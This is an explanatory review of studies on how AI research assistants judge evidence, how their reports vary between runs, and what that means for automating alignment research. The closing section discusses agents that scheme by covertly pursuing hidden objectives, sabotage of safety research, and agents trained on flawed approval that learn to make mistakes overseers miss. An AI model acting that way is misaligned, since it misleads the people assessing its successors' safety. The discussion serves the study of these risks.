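A model that weighs evidence well must call some of it weak. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, tested whether models do this with new hypotheses rather than reviews. They had 26 models propose hypotheses about puzzles taken from recent preprints, then asked the preprints' authors to rate them. The 5,259 scientists who gave usable answers provided 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility and the probability of being true, among other things. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research rated hypotheses on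 the same scales.

None of the three models' ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any scale. The scientists gave weak ideas low marks, while the models rated nearly everything slightly above the middle. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores hardly helped. The models also rated hypotheses from other models as more novel than the authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the models' hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 out of 9, compared with 4.36 for the authors'.

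The authors considered a hypothesis about their own puzzle more probable, and were more willing to pursue it, when it resembled their own hypothesis. This bias could lower the correlations, but it doesn't explain why the models so rarely used the bottom of the scale. An assistant that reads published results has more information than a model that reads a one-line hypothesis, so it might be more selective. If it isn't, it will give weak papers nearly as much weight as strong ones in its reports.

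*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this generosity in AI ratings of complete papers. The study used evaluations from The Unjournal, which pays specialists to assess research in economics and other social sciences and publishes the results. GPT-5 Pro rated 45 of the papers on the same seven criteria as the specialists. Its overall scores averaged 80.6 out of 100, compared with 74.2 for the specialists, and it pulled very high and very low ratings towards the middle.

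GPT-5 Pro still ranked the papers about as a second specialist would have. The rank correlation, which measures whether two raters put papers in a similar order, was 0.43 between pairs of specialists and 0.52 between GPT-5 Pro and the specialists' average. An average is less noisy than one person's rating, and correcting for this lowers the second figure to 0.44. But GPT-5 Pro was much worse than a second specialist at reproducing how far apart the specialists placed the papers. The ordinary correlation, which also reflects the size of these differences, was 0.34 for GPT-5 Pro and 0.57 between specialists.

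The criterion closest to an assistant's task is how well a paper's evidence supports its claims. On this criterion, GPT-5 Pro's rank correlation with the specialists' average was 0.39, or about 0.33 after a similar correction, compared with 0.40 between specialists. With only 45 papers, the difference could be due to chance. The specialists' evaluations were already public, so GPT-5 Pro may have seen some of them in training.

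GPT-5 Pro did better than the five other models Klotzbücher and colleagues tested, which included GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The specialists agreed with each other only moderately, so being as good as another specialist is a modest standard. But it is probably the right one for an unsettled field, which has no consensus for an assistant to match.

### Where AI systems match specialists

The open system OpenScholar has one of the most favourable results. Asai and colleagues had 16 scientists compare its answers with 108 written by other specialists. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time when it ran on its own small model and 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o. They preferred answers from ChatGPT without OpenScholar's search only 31% of the time, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026).

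Length accounts for some of this. The human answers averaged 424 words, while the two versions of OpenScholar averaged 706 and 1,447. The researchers mainly credit the greater breadth and depth of OpenScholar's information. That helps someone who wants to know what a field has published, but it doesn't show that OpenScholar gave the right papers the most weight. A longer answer has more room to mention papers without choosing among them. The researchers also say that such systems can't fully automate literature synthesis.

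*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) deals with a less settled question, whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumours in mice causes breast cancer in people. The evidence on this conflicts. Specialists and four models filled in a long questionnaire about each of 24 papers, which asked about the paper's reliability, the strength of its evidence, and whether it met various criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer, among other things. Three specialists assessed each paper without seeing the models' answers.

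The researchers then added each model to the three specialists as a fourth reviewer and checked whether overall agreement fell. It did not fall with GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano, but it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly because these two rated papers too favourably and were too quick to say that a paper met the criteria for showing that something causes cancer. The models were weakest at noticing contradictions within a paper and at judging methods, where they sometimes failed to comment on sample size.

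This test also depends on how much the specialists agreed, because a model's answers are harder to tell apart from theirs when they disagree with each other. At least two of the three specialists gave the same answer to 92% of the multiple-choice questions. But a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the researchers designed their own measures. The models also agreed with each other more than the specialists did, so a second model's opinion probably adds less than a second specialist's.

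GPT-5's result is still encouraging because it assessed papers with positive, negative and neutral findings much as the specialists did. But it read each paper separately, and nobody asked it or the specialists what the 24 papers together imply about the virus.

### Training on what journals accepted

Better training might make models less generous. Bao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on their scientists' preferences, and it predicted those preferences better than leading judge models did. But few fields have thousands of specialists willing to rate ideas. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, propose using each field's existing record of which journals published which work.

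Researchers sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers using specialists' opinions, which they checked against citation figures and journal rankings in seven of the fields. They then reduced each article to a short pitch containing its research question and theory, without its methods, results, authors or journal. They trained models on thousands of these pitches to predict the journal's tier, then tested them on articles published after June 2025.

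Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best trained model in each field scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology). Leading models without this training, including GPT-5.5 in May 2026, averaged about 32%. In management, the researchers recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, whose majority vote was right 41.6% of the time. A very small model, Qwen3-4B, was right 59.2% of the time after training.

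Whether the trained models learned expertise or prestige depends on what the tiers reflect. The tier labels measure prestige by design, and Gong and colleagues call them a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not for true quality. Editors and reviewers know their fields, so their decisions must reflect some expertise. But those decisions also reflect fashions in topics and theories, and this test can't separate the two. Gong and colleagues point out that different models learned similar patterns, which suggests that the patterns are in the records but doesn't show that they reflect good judgement.

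The pitches also contain no methods or results, so a model trained on them can learn which questions and theories leading journals tend to accept, but not how to tell a sound study from a flawed one. For the same reason, the editors' low score could mean either that they are poor judges or that they judged the ideas on merits that a journal's tier doesn't reflect. If one camp in an unsettled field controls the leading journals, a model trained on their decisions would learn that camp's preferences. The evidence for the model's judgement would be more convincing if the studies it ranked highly also replicated more often.

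Hiding the authors' names keeps one known bias out of the pitch. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which four models reviewed economics papers under different names and affiliations. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured authors from elite institutions. Some of that bias can still return through the label if journals share it.

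### Finding, summarising and weighing

These studies seem to disagree about how good AI systems are partly because they measured different tasks: finding the relevant papers, summarising accurately what each one says, and weighing how much each one should affect the conclusion.

| Study | Finding | Summarising | Weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Partly, since two systems had a chosen library | Yes | Partly, through the grade for balance |
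| Hell and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | No | Partly, by checking support for statements | Only whether both sides appear |
| Asai and colleagues | Yes, combined with summarising | Yes | Not separately |
| *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* | No | Yes | One paper at a time |
| Klotzbücher and colleagues | No | No | One paper at a time |
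| Bao and colleagues | No | No | One untested idea at a time |
| Gong and colleagues | No | No | One idea at a time, by journal tier |

The favourable results come mainly from summarising and from judging single papers. The superconductivity study comes closest to testing how a system weighs a whole disputed literature, but an answer could get a good grade for balance by presenting the different views without saying how strong each one is. The newest systems in the table date from the first half of 2026 or shortly after. Researchers tested GPT-5.5 only on predicting journal tiers and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 only on one reading list, so these studies don't measure how well assistants released since then weigh evidence.

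In the twelve-document case, an assistant could find all twelve documents, summarise each correctly and mention both sides, but still count the nine papers that rest on one early result as nine separate results. It could make this mistake and still score well in all of these studies, because none of them measured whether sources that agree are independent.

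## Why the same question gets different answers

Deep research agents rarely write the same report twice, even with the same model and settings. An agent that overlooks the critique among the twelve documents may find it if the user asks again. Most readers see only one report, so they don't notice this instability.

### Where the differences enter

A language model computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next, and the software around it draws one at random. The software draws unlikely words more often when a setting called temperature is higher, and always takes the most probable word when temperature is 0. Even at 0, a commercial model's answers can vary, because the results of its arithmetic change slightly with the number of requests the provider's computers process together.

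Changing one word in a search query can change the results a lot. A run that searches for "evidence for" a mechanism gets different results from one that searches for "replication of" the original experiment. The same query can also return different results later, because the web changes. Each run then selects pages, summarises them and uses the summary to choose its next query. Two runs that open the same page may note different things from it, so their next searches may differ too.

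Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, turn this process into a mathematical model. They start from a list of all the findings that could bear on a question. The agent's state is a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each finding that its evidence supports so far. Every entry starts at 0, and each round has four steps:

- The agent writes a search query or decides to stop.
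- The search engine returns pages.
- The agent compresses the pages into notes.
- The agent uses the notes to update its row of findings.

The search engine controls one of these steps. The agent controls the other three, which Zhai and colleagues call information acquisition, compression and inference, and which they treat as the three sources of variation. The total variation in each round is the amount inherited from earlier rounds plus what these three sources add.

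To measure it, the researchers run an agent several times on one question and list the answer, findings and citations in each report. A language model decides when two differently worded findings state the same fact. For two reports A and B, the variability of their findings or citations is:

1 − (items in both) / √(items in A × items in B)

The researchers average variability over all pairs of reports. Two reports with 20 citations each, five of them shared, have a variability of 0.75. For answers, variability is the share of pairs that disagree, because each report gives only one answer.

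### Why early steps matter most

Zhai and colleagues tested an agent running on a small open model, Qwen3-30B, with 20 questions and ten runs per question. They chose a search tool designed to return the same results for the same query. They then set the temperature to 0 everywhere except in one of the agent's three steps, in one round. These are the averages over the three steps when that temperature was 1:

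| Round with random draws | Variability of answers | Of findings | Of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Third | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Randomness in the first round had the largest effect because every later round built on it. Averaged over all conditions, the variability of answers was slightly higher when the randomness was in inference (0.49) than when it was in compression (0.45) or in the queries (0.41). More variable runs were not consistently more accurate, so randomness didn't reliably help the agent by making it explore more.

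Findings varied more than citations, with averages of 0.76 and 0.44. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the agent found fairly consistent sources but drew different findings from them. Some of that consistency comes from the search tool, since an ordinary search engine's results would vary more. The reports also contained about 90 findings but only six or seven citations, so the findings had many more ways to differ.

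The researchers tried two kinds of remedy on 20 harder questions with a larger model, Qwen3-235B. They made the model fill in a fixed template whenever it summarised pages or reasoned about them. They also had it draft several sets of queries at the start and keep only the queries the sets had in common. With all the remedies in place, average variability fell from 0.69 to 0.47, and accuracy rose from 24% to 36%. Zhai and colleagues call the drop in variability a 22% reduction, meaning 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a third of the starting level.

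The template seems harmless, but in an unsettled field the filter could remove the one query that would have found a dissenting specialist, if only one draft contained it. The test questions had known answers, so the experiment couldn't detect this kind of loss.

### How little two reports can share

The measure that Hell and colleagues used to compare reading lists, shared items divided by the items on either list, is called Jaccard similarity:

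J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The two reports that cite 20 sources each and share five of them have a similarity of 5/35, or 0.14.

Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's Deep Research the same open-ended question about cybersecurity ten times on one day in April 2026 and compared all 45 pairs of reports. The median similarity was 0.12 for named entities, such as organisations, hacking groups and software products, and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses. A typical report named 162 entities and cited 79 addresses, so two typical reports would share about 35 entities and two addresses.

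The reports overlapped most in the countries and known hacking groups they named, which form short, familiar lists, and least in products and techniques, which number in the thousands. For most kinds of entity, the tenth report still added new names at nearly the same rate as the earlier ones, so the system could have mentioned many more than appeared in the ten runs.

These figures come from one system and one prompt, and a narrower question might have produced much more similar reports. Two different pages can also support the same claim, and one document can have several addresses. Pykälä and Kaski couldn't tell how much of the variation came from the search and how much from the writing, because Google's product doesn't show its intermediate steps.

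Other systems repeat their sources more often. Romanov and Niederer asked three deep research tools, three times each, for papers on a prompting technique. The average Jaccard similarity between runs was 0.31 for ChatGPT, 0.23 for Claude and 0.09 for Gemini. Only three of the 157 papers appeared in all nine reports. A user who reads one report sees a sample of the literature and can't tell from it how different another sample would be.

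### When the documents stay the same

Answers vary less when a model doesn't have to search. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used 72 published surveys of research on language models, each of which sorts its papers into a hierarchy of topics. In one test, models received the titles and abstracts of the papers the survey's expert authors had cited, and only had to organise them. In another, agents received just the topic and had to find the papers themselves. The researchers ran each test three times.

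Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were given the papers and scored on how well they grouped them as the experts did. Across the models, the standard deviation of the scores was 5% to 7% of the average. Seven agents had to search for papers and were scored on the share of the experts' papers they found. Across the agents, the standard deviation was 15% to 25% of the average. The two tests measure different things, so they are only loosely comparable, but the results are consistent with search being a major source of variation.

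The scores don't show that models handle a fixed set of documents the same way each time. Each score is an average over 72 surveys, so a model could move many papers between categories without changing it. Zhai and colleagues compared individual findings instead and saw large differences even with a consistent search tool. Their agent also worked in several rounds, so small differences could grow.

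### Whether the conclusions change too

Two reports can cite different papers and reach the same conclusion. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI*, Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues (2026) followed an agent from its reading to its results as it tried to explain measurements of light from tiny defects in diamond and silicon carbide. The agent read papers, listed physical models that might fit, planned an analysis and carried it out.

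The researchers had the agent write 30 plans for each experiment. They scored the overlap between two plans as twice the number of shared items divided by the total length of the two lists, which gives higher values than Jaccard similarity. The overlap in the papers the agent read was 0.30 to 0.41, depending on the experiment and on whether the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. The physical models it proposed were much more consistent, with an overlap of 0.61 to 0.86.

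The researchers then fixed one plan for each experiment and had the agent carry it out 35 times. The middle half of its estimates for each physical quantity spanned less than 2% of the median. This shows that the agent can execute a plan reliably, but the researchers didn't carry all 30 plans through to a result, so different plans might still have led to different conclusions.

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured how often a final verdict changes. Agents received 700 months of simulated investment returns with eight possible predictors, and had to say whether their own forecasting model would beat the historical average. Some datasets contained a real predictor and others contained only noise. Liu ran each agent three times on 20 datasets of each kind, and counted false alarms in a larger set of 110 noise datasets:

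| Model | All three runs agree, noise only | All three runs agree, real predictor | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 70% | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 15% | 35% |

Two runs of the same commercial model on the same data reached opposite verdicts 12% to 20% of the time. The citations in deep research reports vary far more, but a yes-or-no verdict has little room to vary. Two verdicts chosen at random would agree half the time, while two random lists of web pages would almost never overlap.

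Rewording the instructions changed the verdicts more than repeating the same question did. In a separate test, Liu added a sentence about earlier research to the instructions. Opus 5.5 predicted success in 32% of datasets when the sentence said that such forecasts were very unlikely to work, and in 61% when it said that earlier research had found a real signal. GPT-6.1 Terra's rate rose from 34% to 87%. An agent that reviews the literature before analysing data in effect writes that sentence for itself, and may write a different one each time. This suggests that inconsistent readings of the literature could lead to inconsistent conclusions.

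Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, found that AI models' estimates varied more than their conclusions. They had six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, write code to analyse government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to calculate how the reappointment rate differed between departments and over time, then estimate how it varied with the number of appointments a department made in a year. Across 480 attempts, the estimated slope varied in size and even in sign. Most completed analyses found no statistically significant relationship, as the human analyst had, but a few would have supported the opposite conclusion.

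The estimates fell into clusters, apparently because the models prepared the data in a few different ways, such as sorting records or treating missing values differently. Results differed even at temperature 0. Human analysts also make such choices. Cui and Alexander cite a 2018 experiment by Silberzahn and colleagues in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a significant effect and nine didn't.

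Conclusions can vary as much as the sources cited for them. Zhai and colleagues measured both in the same runs, and on their harder questions, before applying any remedy, the variability was 0.62 for answers and 0.62 for citations. Their model answered only 24% of those questions correctly, so it may often have been guessing. Conclusions are probably stable when the evidence clearly supports one answer or the model already favours one, and much less stable when neither is true. None of these experiments repeated a review of a disputed scientific question and compared the verdicts, which is the test that matters most in an unsettled field.

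### Pooling several runs

Running an agent several times is an obvious response to instability, but the benefit depends on how the user combines the results. Suppose each run has a probability p of finding a decisive critique, and the runs are independent. The probability that at least one of n runs finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability p that a single run finds the critique is 0.3, the chance that at least one of five runs finds it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the user keeps only what a majority of the runs report, at least three of the five have to find the critique, and the chance falls to 16%, which is lower than the 30% chance with a single run.

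| Chance that one run includes an item | At least one of five runs includes it | A majority of five runs includes it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 1% |
| 30% | 83% | 16% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 84% |

The same table shows the drawback of keeping everything the runs produce. If each run has a 10% chance of inventing a particular false claim, the combined report of five runs will contain it 41% of the time, whereas a majority vote would almost always remove it. A user can still combine the sources from every run and then check them, because it is usually easy to check whether a paper exists and is relevant. A majority vote is better suited to claims that are hard to check and that most runs would get right.

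Real runs aren't independent, because the same model tends to miss the same things. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) measured this in a review of research on the social meaning of gaze. GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 titles and abstracts twice, in the same way, to decide which papers to keep for full reading. The two runs agreed on 91.7% of the records.

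The researchers also identified 316 records that belonged in the review. The first run kept 261 of them and the second kept 262, but only the first run kept 14 of these records, and only the second kept another 15. Combining the runs recovered 276 of the 316. Keeping only the records that both runs kept would have left 247.

Both runs missed the other 40. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have shared only about nine. The correlation between the misses is about 0.68, so by the rough formula for effective number of opinions, even a very large number of runs would be worth less than 1.5 independent readers. GPT-5.4 almost always kept some records and almost always missed others, and repetition helped only with the few in between.

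Adding a different reader recovered more records than running GPT-5.4 a second time. Two GPT-5.4 runs recovered 276 of the 316 records, the review's lead author and GPT-5.4 recovered 307, and the lead author and a team of student assistants recovered 310. The latter two pairs also kept about 100 more records for full reading than the two GPT-5.4 runs did. The study somewhat favours the human pair, because the researchers could only confirm records that at least one of four screenings had kept, and both human screenings were among the four. Still, the human pair recovered far more records than the two GPT-5.4 runs. The two human screenings agreed on only 72.8% of all records, but this disagreement was useful because they missed different papers.

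The same caution applies to the critique among the twelve documents. An average success rate of 30% could mean that every run has a 30% chance of finding such a critique. It could also mean that the agent always finds the 30% of critiques that use the same vocabulary as the question and never finds the rest. Five runs would still find only 30%. In that case, changing the queries, for example by searching directly for failed replications, or using a different search engine would help more than adding runs.

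### Stable answers can still be wrong

Instability and error are different problems. Suppose an assistant estimates a probability many times. Its bias is the gap between its long-run average estimate and the correct value, and its variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around that average. If the runs are independent, the expected squared error of the average of n runs is:

bias² + variance / n

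Averaging more runs reduces the variation between runs but not the bias. In the twelve-document example, suppose the correct probability for the mechanism is 9%, but an assistant that counts all nine supporting papers separately gives 90% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single run is typically off by about 81 points, and so is the average of a hundred runs.

The customised GPT-5.1 assistants that repeated fringe physics were an extreme case, since their wrong answers hardly changed when the researchers asked again. Liu's results show that wrong answers can also be consistent in an ordinary analysis. GPT-6.1 Terra gave the same verdict three times on 70% of the noise datasets, yet it raised a false alarm on 44% of the larger set. For Opus 5.5, differences between runs explained only 26% of the variance in its verdicts on datasets of the same kind. The rest came from differences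 between the datasets, so some chance patterns probably misled it every time.

Liu reduced those false alarms to between 0% and 3% by telling the models to predict success only if they could reject chance at the 5% level, after accounting for everything they had tried. But the models also became worse at finding real predictors. Opus 5.5's detection rate for the strongest ones fell from 74% to 45%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 59% to 6%. This explicit standard of evidence mostly made the models more cautious, which is useful only if false alarms do more harm than missed discoveries.

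Agreement between different companies' models isn't a reliable safeguard either, because a user could easily mistake a tendency the models share for confirmation. For ten of the surveys in *TaxoBench*, Zhang and colleagues had two graduate students organise the same papers as the models. On a scale where 100% means identical groupings and 0% means no more agreement than chance, the models agreed with each other at 46% and the students at 23%. But the students' hierarchies were much closer to the experts'. On a score for how well the chain of topics above each paper matched the experts' version, the students averaged 54% and the models 28%, about what a hierarchy with no organisation would get. The models' hierarchies were shallower than the experts', which the score penalises heavily, but after a correction for depth the students still led one of the strongest models by 13 points.

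Inconsistent answers are limited evidence about how well an assistant judges expertise. If it reads the same documents five times and backs one theory in three runs and its rival in two, some of those verdicts must be wrong, and the user shouldn't rely on any one of them. But the split may also accurately reflect how close the question is. An assistant that considers two theories almost equally likely will switch between them if the prompt forces it to choose, though its probability estimates might hardly change. For an unsettled question, it makes more sense to ask for a probability and the reasons behind it, then check whether those stay the same across runs. The share of runs that favour a theory is not the probability that the theory is true, since every run may overweight the same famous paper.

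A stable verdict is also hard to interpret when the sources keep changing. If ten reports reach the same conclusion but cite almost entirely different pages, a broad body of evidence may support it. Or the model may have learned the conclusion in training and found a few pages to support it in each run. Repeating the question can't show which explanation is right. A tester could instead remove the documents that support the verdict, or replace them with equally good ones that oppose it, and run the agent again. If the verdict stayed the same, the documents probably weren't the reason for it.

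## What this means for automated alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems safe and faithful to human intentions. AI companies want AI systems to do a growing share of this work, which is called automated alignment research. The main reason, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is that human researchers are slow and few, so they will probably fall behind if AI speeds up its own development while safety still depends on them.

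Carlsmith focuses on an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term from the researcher Jan Leike. It means AI labour that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. An alignment MVP should be easier to build than a safe superintelligence, and it could then help to build one.

An alignment researcher has to decide which published claims to build on. If an AI doing this work misjudges those claims, it could pass its mistakes on to the systems it is supposed to make safe, whereas a bad literature review usually misleads only its readers.

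### Where the plan stands in late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much AI research AI systems already do. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company's model Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

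Anthropic started from about 15,000 tasks found in internal records and messages. Claude investigated how the company does each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, so Claude was in effect grading its own contribution. The estimate measures how much of the work in AI development Claude leads. It doesn't single out alignment work or measure the quality of what Claude does.

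*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured something closer to research skill by giving 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model planned experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent did the programming for all of them. The standard for each problem was the best attempt by a human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as these experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost about a thirtieth as much. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although improvement in their final scores has not sped up in the same way.

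Neither figure measures whether a model can judge disputed claims. In *TasteVal*, the researchers choose the problem, and a score shows how well each attempt worked. The models did not have to read papers from two rival camps and decide which to build on.

Models have also done some alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes a study from April 2026 in which models worked on weak-to-strong supervision, where a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. This stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The work is also scored, by the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best that the training closes. In *AI models aren’t yet general-purpose alignment scientists* (2026), Anthropic said "fuzzier" research would be much harder for its automated researchers.

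The newest models still fall short on some ordinary research work. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Our latest work* that it had tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Alignment as an unsettled field

Many results in alignment research are experimental and can be checked by other researchers. But some of the central questions are unsettled, such as whether a method that works on today's models will work on much more capable ones. Specialists also disagree about which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten safety researchers score research proposals. Before any discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal out of a pair only 53% of the time, about the 50% expected by chance.

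Much of the alignment literature appears on forums. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, is a forum post. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also cites forum posts. An assistant that ranks sources by journal or citation count will therefore have little information to use.

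Comments on a forum post can contain quick, useful criticism that an assistant will miss if it retrieves only the text of the post. When *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* appeared on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, a commenter noticed that one figure showed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a paper that came out in December 2025, although the model had been released that October.

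The same people also appear repeatedly. Joe Benton of Anthropic co-wrote both *TASTE* and a report on Anthropic's automated researchers. He also worked with Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues on *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), which tests models on arguments that experiments can't settle. Bowkis and colleagues base the plan they criticise partly on proposals by Carlsmith, Leike and Joshua Clymer, and they thank Leike and Clymer for review and discussions. Showing a critique to the people it concerns is good practice and probably improved the paper. But an assistant that treats all these publications as independent will overestimate how many separate opinions there are.

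Some authors work for companies with a stake in the answer. Anthropic sells Claude, and its staff helped write *TASTE*, in which an Anthropic model came first. That model still did much worse than people, so the result does little to promote it, but readers should know who ran the test. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a team for automated alignment research at Google DeepMind, a subsidiary of a for-profit company. An assistant can't ignore everyone with a stake, because company researchers have the closest access to the models.

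Baig and colleagues point out that misalignment research often involves forecasting the risks of future AI, with no ground truth to evaluate the forecasts against. Some of these forecasts will eventually prove right or wrong, but, as Carlsmith says of futurism in general, the answer isn't available when people have to evaluate the work.

### Can models judge safety proposals?

*TASTE* comes closest to testing how well models judge contested alignment research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When Baig and colleagues kept only the revised judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident, agreement with other researchers rose from 53% to 68%. They then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and they estimate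 that another researcher would agree on these pairs 77% of the time.

Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs. The other 18 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had agreement rates statistically indistinguishable from chance. Fable 5's agreement rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, so some of the gap may close as models improve. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

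One fault looks fixable. When both proposals in a pair answered the same research question, the models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 of them. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions.

The discussions also show why specialists disagree. In 32% of disagreements, a researcher had misread the proposal, both had found it confusing, or one didn't know about earlier work. Talking can fix these problems. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, for example about how future AIs will behave, and 21% came from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success.

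A commenter on the forum copy of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The schedule supports this doubt, since they had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. Baig and colleagues also kept the cases on which researchers agree, because they needed a standard to score the models against. A model could match that standard perfectly and still be poor at judging the proposals that divide the field.

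In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models a 2025 snapshot of the literature and compared the models' research proposals with what researchers published in 2026, rather than asking for opinions. The models matched the broad directions but fell well short on cited literature and specific ideas. This standard rewards models for predicting a field's next work, even though an unsettled field may be pursuing the wrong work.

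### Starting with checkable research

Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. Sometimes they can measure progress with a number, such as a model's error when it predicts text. In ordinary science, they also have to answer vaguer questions, such as whether a hypothesis fits the data, but they can keep correcting their answers with experiments and mathematics. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, they can only think and argue. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough but doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense, because people could test it with experiments and mathematics.

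Alignment research includes both experimental and conceptual work. In some experiments, researchers give a model a hidden objective and test whether auditors discover it. Conceptual work includes describing the dangers of a system that doesn't exist yet and deciding what evidence would show that it is safe. People have a much worse record of resolving conceptual disagreements than experimental ones, so it will be harder to tell whether an AI has done conceptual work well.

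Carlsmith therefore wants to automate experimental alignment research first. It has the same feedback from experiments as other sciences, and the experiments run at computer speed. Large numbers of automated researchers could then study how to evaluate conceptual alignment research. For example, experimenters could test whether physicists from other areas can reproduce recent string theory results with the help of an AI that is good at string theory but has never seen those results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people find more of them with an AI's help. Or they could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that people can still grade, and use the results to estimate how far to trust it on problems that nobody can grade.

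This proposal is closely related to the novice's problem. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it, much as Goldman's novice can examine either an expert's arguments or the expert. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask about its authors' reputation and how it was peer reviewed. Researchers often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to get the answer right, but such evidence is harder to get for an AI, so they have to rely more on evaluating the research itself.

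Carlsmith acknowledges that the order also has a limit, because someone has to combine many experimental results into a judgement that a system is safe, and that judgement is partly conceptual. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

### How a safety assessment can mislead without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on that final judgement. In the plan they describe, an AI called Agent N works with human researchers on making its successor, Agent N+1, safe. They end with an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of:

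P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

If developers judge Agent N+1 likely enough to be safe, they deploy it, and it then helps to assess Agent N+2. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment can be badly wrong even if the first agent isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective) and no agent sabotages the research.

Their argument starts from the difference between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper implies, which don't. Alignment research has many fuzzy tasks because nobody can safely test a dangerous system by giving it the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as weaker models or tests of honesty, and then judge how much they can infer about the real system from the results.

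Human judgement is reliable on some fuzzy tasks, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, but systematically flawed on others. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. If people train an agent by rewarding work they approve of, and their judgement is flawed in this way, the agent will learn to make the mistakes they don't notice.

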